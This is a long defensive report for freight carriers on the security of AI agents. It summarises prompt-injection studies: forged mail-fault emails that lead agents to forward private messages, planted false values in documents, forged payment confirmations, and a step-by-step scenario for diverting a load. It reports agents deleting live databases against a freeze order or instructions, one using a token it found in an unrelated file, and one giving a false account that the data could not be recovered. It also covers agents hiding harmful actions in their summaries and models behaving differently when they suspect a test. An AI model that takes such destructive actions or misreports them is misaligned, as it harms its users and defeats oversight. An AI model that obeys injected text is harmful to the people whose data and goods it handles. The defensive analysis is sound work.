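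An attacker injects an instruction to make the agent do something its task didn't call for. The most detailed measurements of this come from email agents, not logistics agents. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), Wu, Nan and colleagues attacked agents that search, write, send and delete emails. A later revision of the study covers six models released in 2025 or early 2026, three from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.5).

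When an email simply ordered the agent to abandon its instructions and do something else, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% to 8% of attempts. The researchers' own method disguises part of the email as a fault report from the mail system and presents the attacker's desired action as the repair, which avoids openly contradicting the agent's instructions. An agent asked to summarise the inbox then forwards private messages because it treats this as necessary to finish the summary.

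The attack worked in 353 of 480 attempts (73.54%). The attempts had four goals: stealing private emails, sending phishing messages, showing the user false content, and deleting emails or flooding the mailbox with drafts. The attack succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%). In all 353 successes, the model treated the forged fault as real in its written reasoning. When the researchers removed the fault but kept the rest of the story, the success rate fell to 23%. Four popular spam and phishing detectors each flagged fewer than 10% of the hostile emails.

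Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on 63 working email applications from public code-sharing sites. Their only goal was to steal data, and they kept trying until they succeeded with all 63. This took an average of 1.84 attempts when they varied the model and 1.89 when they varied the email service. Some hostile emails failed, but an attacker who could send a second or third usually needed no more than that, and a logistics company can hardly stop strangers from emailing it more than once.

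The researchers notified 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The reports led to 16 CVE IDs, identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaws were unfixed when the researchers published.

An attacker could probably adapt the forged fault to freight. A rejected dock appointment, a lapsed insurance certificate or a closed warehouse would each give an agent a reason to change something before finishing its task. Wu and colleagues didn't test such stories. In their most effective defence, separate software checked with the mail provider whether the fault existed, and checked that the proposed action suited the user's request, before the agent acted. This blocked all 480 attempts. When they only marked the email as outside text or warned the model about such claims, the attack still succeeded in 61% to 73% of attempts. The researchers designed the check against their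 own attack, so other attacks might get past it. Still, a carrier could do something similar by looking up an appointment in the warehouse's booking system before changing a destination because of it.

### False facts in ordinary fields

Suppose a thief replaces the bank account number on a supplier's invoice with their own. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, so scanning it for suspicious commands would find nothing. Even a model that resisted every injection would pay the thief, because its job is to pay the account on the invoice. The carrier has to compare the account number with a record the sender couldn't have changed, and confirm any difference by calling the supplier at a phone number it already had.

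Amit demonstrates a more elaborate version on a fictional travel agent called Varda, which may issue a ticket only after a successful payment. The attacker chats with Varda to learn its rules, the names of its tools and the format of a payment confirmation, then inserts a forged confirmation for the right amount into the conversation. Varda treats it as real and calls the booking tool. That tool requires a transaction number but doesn't check that the payment exists, so the attacker gets a ticket without paying.

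Akamai sells software to detect such attacks, and Amit invented the target, so the demonstration doesn't show how often they succeed. But the flaw is easy to look for in real software. For example, if a parts-ordering tool accepts an approval number, it should look up the number itself instead of relying on the agent to have checked it.

Attackers can also use injected instructions to introduce false information. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested this on industrial paperwork, including supplier quotes, customs documents and maintenance notes. Of the four studies in this section, its tasks are the closest to logistics. The researchers asked five models to turn artificial documents into structured records. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 57.0% when the hostile text was inside the document and 73.2% when the researchers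 added it to the end of the model's instructions. An outside supplier would normally have access only to the document.

The overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Three small models that companies can run themselves, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, failed in 84–90% of trials. GPT-4o failed in 55.8%, and a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, failed in 10.7%. All but the Claude model are more than two years old. The small models' results are more relevant to a company that runs a small model to save money than to one using a leading model.

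The type of attack also mattered. Text telling the model to ignore its instructions worked in 30% of trials on GPT-4o and never on Claude. Text telling it to replace a correct value with a false one worked in 100% of trials on GPT-4o and 45% on Claude. On maintenance work orders, this second type of attack worked in 97% of trials across all five models. The researchers suggest that such text resembles a routine correction, which a model would normally be right to accept.

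These percentages may be somewhat too high because a program scored the outputs by searching for telltale text, and it might have counted a warning that repeated the false value as a successful attack. In one procurement test, Claude flagged an attempt to cut a price to one cent and kept the real total of $11,040. The models had no tools, so the study measured only false records, not the orders or repairs that might follow.

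### Bargaining and claims of authority

Some people who try to influence the agent have a legitimate reason to contact it. A carrier wants a higher rate, a customer wants a late fee removed, and someone who claims to be a vice president wants a load released immediately. The agent can't ignore them all, since negotiating with them may be its job. Filtering out outsiders' instructions won't work here, because the whole conversation consists of an outsider's requests.

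*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured how often models gave in to customers seeking money or favours. It used 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of customer service, none of them freight. Each model wrote one reply, and two AI judges scored it from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the customer. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the attacker.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded, after one message |
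|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |

These figures are adjusted for differences between the scenarios and between the judges. All the models except GPT-4o came out in 2025. Attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o, so a company can't assume that a newer model resists them better. The kind of service made an even bigger difference. About 56% of attacks succeeded in airline support and 28% at a hotel front desk, compared with 6% or less in healthcare and second-hand sales. Airline support may be the closest to freight, where customers also ask for new bookings and refunds.

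The most effective technique was to split a request into harmless-looking parts and have the model combine them, which worked about 26% of the time. Zhang tested only the first reply, whereas a carrier negotiating a rate might send ten messages. The models also couldn't issue refunds, so a "success" meant that the model promised to comply or showed willingness to. The two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested.

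A policy check can limit these losses even if the agent remains just as easy to persuade. The check is ordinary code outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call according to written rules. If it blocks any booking more than 10% above the target rate, a carrier that talks the agent into agreeing to 30% above the target still won't get the booking. The agent's emails need a similar limit, because the carrier may try to enforce a promise the agent made in writing. The company should verify the supposed vice president's identity through its own login system, never from what they write.

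### From one email to a diverted load

The hypothetical carrier is delivering a trailer of electronics to a customer's warehouse. A thief has stolen the email password of one of the customer's employees and used it to find the load number, the delivery time and the carrier's email address for appointments. Criminals already use stolen logins to intercept freight information, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Freight fraud*.

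The thief uses the customer's email account to reply to a genuine thread, reporting a fault in the warehouse's appointment system and offering a new delivery address as the solution. The customer could have prevented this by requiring a second proof of identity at login. The carrier's email system is less likely to catch the message, because it comes from the customer's real account. A filter might notice the odd wording, but the filters that Wu and colleagues tested missed most of their hostile emails.

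The agent opens the message thread to confirm the next day's appointments, and the program copies the entire message into the model's input. The carrier could have given the agent only the load number and proposed time, with no free text. Without that restriction, the outcome depends on whether the model detects the hostile instruction in the message. The model fails to detect it and calls the "change destination" tool.

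The carrier has its best chances to stop the theft at this point. Confirming an appointment doesn't require changing an address, so under least privilege the agent wouldn't have had the tool for changing addresses during this task. If it did, a policy check could have refused any address not already on file for that customer, provided the agent couldn't add addresses to the file itself. An approval gate could also have held the change for a dispatcher to review. The dispatcher would need to check by phoning the warehouse on a number from the carrier's own records, since a reply to the email would go to the thief.

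The dispatch software sends the new address to the driver, who might call to question it. The warehouse might also report that the truck hasn't arrived, unless the thief has used the agent to postpone the appointment. The carrier could guard against that by having separate software notify a second contact at the customer of every address change. The last chance to stop the theft is at the dock, where the driver could refuse to unload until the person there gives a code that the customer chose when placing the order and never sent by email.

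An email filter, or the model's own resistance, only works if it detects that the message is hostile. The address check works even if the message looks legitimate, because it tests only the address. It would also catch a typing error, or a false address sent without any instruction.

### What criminals were doing in 2026

Criminals are experimenting with prompt injection, but there is far more public evidence of attempts than of losses. Google searched for common injection phrases in an archive of the public web that takes in two to three billion pages a month, then used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people review what remained. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to win favourable treatment from AI search tools, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep AI systems away. A few were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew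 by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google's web search for injections didn't cover private email, which is probably the main route into a logistics agent, and it could have missed unusual wording. The security company Forcepoint also searched the web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

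Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found more serious intentions. It catalogued 22 techniques on live websites, and some of the sites tried to get agents to make payments. One page selling a dubious product contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a reviewer in actual use.

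In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. If these tools become cheap, attackers will be able to use them without understanding how they work.

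A limited search of news since June 2026 found no public case of a logistics agent hijacked by prompt injection, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A carrier that lost a load this way would see a missing truck and an address change made by its own agent, and might reasonably report an ordinary theft or a software error. The carrier could identify the email that caused the change only if it had recorded what the model read beforehand.

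## Judging how far to rely on the model's own resistance

In the diverted-load example, the thief's email worked because the model failed to recognise a hostile instruction. If models almost always recognised such instructions, the carrier could worry less about other safeguards. The best models of late 2026 resist them far better than those of a year earlier, but their resistance varies with who is attacking, how often and in what setting.

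Researchers measure resistance with the attack success rate. This is either the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, or the share of tested scenarios in which it does so at least once. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. They succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but at least once in 13 of the scenarios (33%), so a vendor could truthfully quote either percentage.

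### The newest models on office tasks

The most recent comparison, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* (November 2026), adds attacks to GDPval, an existing set of professional office tasks. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in the real world, and they aim to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems.

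| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The error margins of neighbouring models at the top of the table overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is clear. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models PromptArmor originally tested, so a carrier that buys an agent without asking which model runs it could easily get a weak one. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, and its predecessor's 7.6% is only a rough guide to how well it resists attacks.

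PromptArmor sells defences against these attacks and promotes the benchmark partly on how often its attacks succeed, so it has a reason to choose effective attacks. That probably affects the overall attack success rate more than the ranking of the models. The leaderboard also labels its scores "k=5", which most likely means five tries per case, but it doesn't show whether a model fails a case when only one of the five attacks succeeds.

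### How researchers test resistance

The easiest method is to run a fixed test set such as AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024). Each scenario combines an ordinary task with hostile text in something a tool returns, and the attack usually counts as successful if the agent makes a forbidden tool call. Anyone can run the same attacks on two models and compare the results. But the attacks become outdated, and a new one may still work on a model that resists all of them. Anthropic stopped reporting results on another fixed test set because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

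Contests bring in new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

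In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it in its final answer. In one, a fake marketing email got the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the inbox summary. The freight equivalent would be an agent that changes a delivery address and then reports that it confirmed all the next day's appointments. A dispatcher who reads only the agent's summaries would miss the address change.

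An expert attacker's success rate could be well above the rates Dziemian and colleagues report, which average beginners' attempts with experts'. The researchers note that a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence. It is therefore too reassuring to treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single message, as the researchers do on the grounds that contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. On the other hand, most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

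A third method uses an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan's program Shade tries an attack, learns from the result and improves the next one. This is closer to how a determined criminal would work, and the attacks succeed much more often than with the other methods.

### How far the rates have fallen

Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks in its contests that worked on several models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for 1,130 such attacks in 28 scenarios. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used a larger version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

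| Model | Version of the test | Success after 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 5's rates roughly doubled between the two versions. In September, Anthropic also let its safety filters route some requests to an older model, as they do for customers. It found that this routing made little difference to its Fable models' results on this benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely cause of the increase. A low score on last quarter's attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist next quarter's.

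Anthropic published these figures for its own models and its competitors'. It tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection, whereas the other models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude. But FrontierBreach gives Opus 5 a 10.0% success rate and places three newer models from Google and OpenAI ahead of it, so a carrier shouldn't choose a model based on one company's benchmark.

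How the agent connects to other software may matter as much as the choice of model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat reported a similar difference for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in one coding test, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it controlled a screen. These results favour connecting the hypothetical carrier's agent to the dispatch software through tools, if possible, over letting it click through the screens.

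A carrier that reads 300 messages a day may also prefer a cheaper model. Cheaper models can be less resistant to attack. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 30.4% of cases against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the two other versions of GPT-5.6. The gap may be closing. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

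A model that resists injection may still obey a dishonest user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. When tested as an agent, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A thief who has stolen a dispatcher's login can give the agent orders directly, without injecting anything.

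### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker making 15 attempts would have a 3.0% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.998¹⁵). Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The gap between the measured success rate of repeated attacks and the rate expected if attempts were independent is wider for models that fail more often. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% would grow to 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have produced 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

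The attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to be weak in particular situations. Suppose a model never gives in in 24 of 25 scenarios, and each attempt in the remaining one has a 5% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is then 0.2%, as it was for Opus 5. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 54% chance of having broken the weak scenario, which averages out to 2.1% across all 25. After 300 attempts, the average is 4%, and it never rises further. If the 300 attempts were independent, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the average would be 45%.

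This example is invented, but it comes close to the July figures. The carrier has one agent with one set of tools, not an average of 25, so it can't tell from the published average whether its agent is in the weak situation. If it is, a persistent thief will almost certainly get through, but otherwise the same thief may write for months without success.

The 0.2% applies only to attacks that skilled people wrote and that had already worked on other models. Nearly all of the 300 messages the agent reads each day come from people with ordinary business, so it would also be wrong to multiply 0.2% by 300 and expect 0.6 hijackings a day.

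The carrier needs to know how many hostile messages it receives, but there is no good figure for freight. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile, or about 110 a year. At Opus 5's July rate for a single attempt, the carrier could expect 0.22 successful attacks a year, or one every four and a half years. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, it could expect 3.4 a year. These averages hold even when attempts aren't independent, provided the hostile messages resemble those in the test. But the successes would probably cluster, with none for years and then several in a week, once a thief finds wording that works and reuses it.

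Even a low success rate could be profitable for a thief, because one stolen load would pay for a great many emails. If 15 messages have a 2.0% chance of hijacking an agent, a thief who sends 15 to each of 1,000 carriers would hijack about 20 agents. The number could be much higher or lower if all the carriers used the same vendor's agent, because a message that hijacked one copy would probably hijack many.

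### Attackers who practise, and filters that slow them down

Anthropic used Shade to test its models as coding agents. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. In September it introduced a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

Anthropic ran the test with and without an input filter, which checks what a tool returns and flags anything that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The table shows results for the stronger version, with the models' extended reasoning on.

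| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Attempts that succeeded, with filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

In July, 0.56% of attempts against this same model, Opus 5, had succeeded. Some of the increase comes from requests handed over to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and accounted for every successful attack, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The handover rate was under 10% when Fable 5.1 called tools, but a carrier should still ask its vendor whether a second model ever answers in place of the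 first, and how well that second model resists attacks.

Anthropic regards this attacker as far more privileged than a real one, who wouldn't know the target system and would risk detection with each attempt. That is fair for an agent a carrier has built for itself, but less convincing for a standard product, because a thief could rent the same model, perhaps even subscribe to the same agent, and practise in private. Shade's success after training only on earlier models shows that such practice can carry over to a new target, though only in coding. When Anthropic had Shade attack models operating a screen, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts.

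The filter cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth, but attacks still succeeded in every scenario within 200 attempts. The filter therefore helps a lot against a criminal who sends one email to each company and moves on, but it only delays one who keeps trying. It helped Sonnet 5 much less, so a carrier can't assume that a filter will cut every model's rate by the same proportion.

Filters work better when combined with a check on what the agent is about to do. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios and succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts. They never succeeded once Anthropic added its filter and a second model that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. However, zero successes in 1,100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 0.3%. The attackers had also developed their methods against an older model,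 Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against these two defences.

A filter can't detect a lie that contains nothing suspicious. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to act. In the other, the sender only mentioned that an automatic reply would be fine. Two Meta filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No filter could have done well, because the claim is false only if the user never gave that authority, and nothing in the email shows whether the user did. A filter would have the same problem with a message telling a carrier's agent that the dispatcher has already approved a new dock.

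False alarms also limit how useful filters are. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of genuine messages, the hypothetical carrier would have three false alarms to review each day. If one message in 1,000 were hostile, employees would see about ten false alarms for every real attack, and many would start releasing messages without reading them.

### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

According to SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

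Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more precise reason. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts such as who asked for it, whose interests it affects and who approved it. An attacker can always invent facts that, if true, would make a harmful action appropriate. If an agent can't check such claims, any fixed rule for handling them will lead it to accept some false ones or reject some true ones.

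Their experiments support the argument. Standard attacks on an email assistant worked less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that manipulated the apparent circumstances reached a success rate of 96.7%. The researchers also found that permission for one request could carry over to another in the same message, in up to 65% of cases. This could happen when a customer's email asks the agent to confirm an appointment, which it may do, and to change the address, which it may not.

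Training a model to resist injections didn't necessarily help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist them. When the user asked only for a summary and the email claimed prior authorisation, the ordinary model sent an unauthorised reply 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. In a separate test, neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections, but the ordinary model warned the user of 90% of them and SecAlign of only 55%. A carrier needs those warnings because a thief who fails with one message may try again by telephone.

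Optimists point to how fast the measured success rates of prompt injection have dropped. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post quoted by Willison (2026). In Anthropic's earlier browser test of 129 scenarios without safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them.

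Progress has been less steady than those three numbers suggest. In what appears to be the same browser test, the rate was 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.5 covered only one setting and already known attacks, so they can't confirm the trend. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its general behaviour audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company hasn't reported how much the results changed. Those audits weren't injection tests, but the same doubt applies to any laboratory figure.

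The pessimists' argument has limits as well. Even if some attack will always work, successful attacks may still be rare, and a carrier can tolerate a very rare failure if the damage is small. The argument also depends on the agent being unable to check what it reads, but much of what matters in freight can be checked, such as delivery addresses and dock appointments. When a claim can't be checked, the carrier can have an employee decide, though this causes some delay for honest customers. Companies already accept a similar risk when they employ clerks, who can also be fooled by a convincing forged approval.

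The two sides partly describe different attacks. The falling rates mostly concern planted instructions, and the impossibility argument doesn't rule out successful attacks of that kind becoming very rare. Better resistance to instructions won't solve the separate problem of false claims about ordinary business. The hypothetical carrier can therefore expect a strong current model to stop most injected instructions. But it shouldn't rely on that resistance alone to prevent a stranger's email from leading to a changed delivery address or a closed brake defect, because Opus 5 went from nearly unbeatable to beaten in every scenario within six weeks, when someone built a better attacker.

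### What the tests leave out in freight

In the Gray Swan contest, the agents with tools worked in online shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development. Some of the agents that operated a screen used booking systems and approval pages, probably the closest the contest came to a carrier's work. FrontierBreach's office tasks may overlap with freight paperwork, but its attackers wanted data, ransoms and control of systems rather than cargo.

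None of the results above measures how often an agent books a false carrier, redirects a truck or marks a defect as repaired because of something it read. The study closest to this subject, by Watson and colleagues, tested models without tools. In the contest, each attacker could send only one message, so it did not cover long negotiations or false notes saved in an agent's memory.

Drivers' messages are another gap in testing. They are short, often misspelled and sometimes urgent. An agent that mistakes too many of them for attacks could ignore a driver who reports failing brakes. A useful freight test would have to count the genuine messages an agent wrongly treats as attacks, as well as the attacks that succeed.

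## Finding and removing access the agent does not need

The diverted-load theft would have failed if the agent had been unable to change a delivery address. Removing access also limits the damage from honest mistakes. Finding out what the agent can do is the hard part, because companies rarely give an agent too much access on purpose.

### How agents end up with too much access

Excess permissions are hard to notice because the agent seems to work well, whereas missing ones make it fail on its first day. The quickest way to prevent those failures is to let the agent use an existing account. If the account belongs to an employee, the agent also gets any rights left over from that person's earlier jobs. If it is a service account (one that programs use instead of people), several programs may share it, so it has every right that any of them needs. When programs share an account, the company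 can't tell from the log which one made a change, or cancel one program's access without stopping the others.

Some software checks permissions only when the agent starts, then reuses the result. An agent that started on Monday might still edit a customer's shipments on Thursday, even though the customer withdrew the agent's permission on Tuesday. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that attackers can exploit these outdated approvals.

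Companies also add rights and forget to remove them. For example, a carrier might let its agent edit bank details for one weekend while the company moves to new accounting software. If nobody withdraws the right on Monday, everything still works, so the mistake is easy to miss.

General tools are the easiest to underestimate. A tool that runs any database command can change a destination or close a brake defect report, even if the company has limited the agent's other tools. It may also bypass the checks that the dispatch software would run and the log entries it would write for the same change. Developers like such a tool because it replaces dozens of specific ones, but the shorter list of tools can make the agent's access look more limited than it is.

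### A confused deputy in the purchasing department

The six agencies' guidance includes an invented example of a company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The attack develops in five steps:

1. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first installs the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.
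3. An attacker takes control of a minor tool that the agent uses, which the company had considered low-risk.
4. Through this tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests.
5. The agent changes contracts and approves payments using its own rights, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

The log looks normal because every entry is accurate. The purchasing agent, which approves payments every day, did approve this one, but the log doesn't show whose request led to the approval. To spot the fraud, an auditor would have to compare the payment with other evidence, such as a delivery record or a saved copy of what the agent read. Checking the payment against the contract might not help, because the agent could also edit the contract.

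In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat product for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. The thieves didn't need to trick an agent, because the tokens let them copy those records directly. They then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

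The thieves used the Drift tokens without involving the model, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped Drift's customers. If a vendor's agent holds a token that can edit all of a carrier's shipments, anyone who steals the token can edit them. The carrier therefore has to limit the token's permissions in the transport management system, as well as the tools the vendor shows to the model.

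### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counted eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the live data because testing and live use shared one database. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data.

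Replit now keeps separate development and live databases. The agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the live one, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores every warning.

A similar case affected car rental companies in April 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for these companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the agent deleted PocketOS's database in that time. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental companies temporarily lost access to bookings and customer records.

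The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched the code, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live data. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS had created that token only to manage web addresses.

Accounts differ on why the token could do so much more. The AI Incident Database blames the hosting company, Railway, for offering no way to restrict such tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's position that narrower tokens existed but this one had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Railway recovered the data and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that customers could now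 reverse such deletions for 48 hours.

PocketOS never meant to give the agent this token. A carrier that reviewed only the agent's official tools would miss similar credentials, such as a dispatch password in an old email or shared spreadsheet that the agent can read.

### When agents pick the more powerful tool

Both cases are single incidents, but researchers have measured how often agents use more access than a task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as business, databases and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, three with modest rights and three with excessive ones, and any of the six could complete it.

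In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. The three narrower tools made the change through the personnel department's normal process. The broader ones wrote directly to the database, forced the change through an administrator's console, or used a master credential to update every company directory.

The researchers made the narrower tools fail with temporary errors, as real software sometimes does, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool before trying all three narrower ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

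Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A carrier could expect the same pattern when its dispatch software is unreliable, which is also when employees are busiest and least likely to notice the agent using broader tools.

Ordinary safety training didn't solve the problem of agents choosing tools with more access than a task needs. Training one small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests raised its refusal rate for them from 22% to 86%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50% to 61%. A request to do a legitimate task isn't harmful, so training the model to refuse harmful requests didn't teach it to avoid using an administrator's tool for that task.

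In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) tried telling the agent how powerful each tool was. They reran all 544 tasks on eight models and labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a score from 1 to 10. In other runs, they instructed the model to use the least access necessary and to retry a failed tool before moving to a more powerful one.

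The labels cut the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. This measure does not count cases where an agent tries each narrower tool once and then uses a broader one. The broader tool was still unnecessary in those cases, because every narrower tool worked on the second try. For the five larger models, the next table counts every task in which the agent used a broader tool at any point.

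| Model | No guidance | Labels only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

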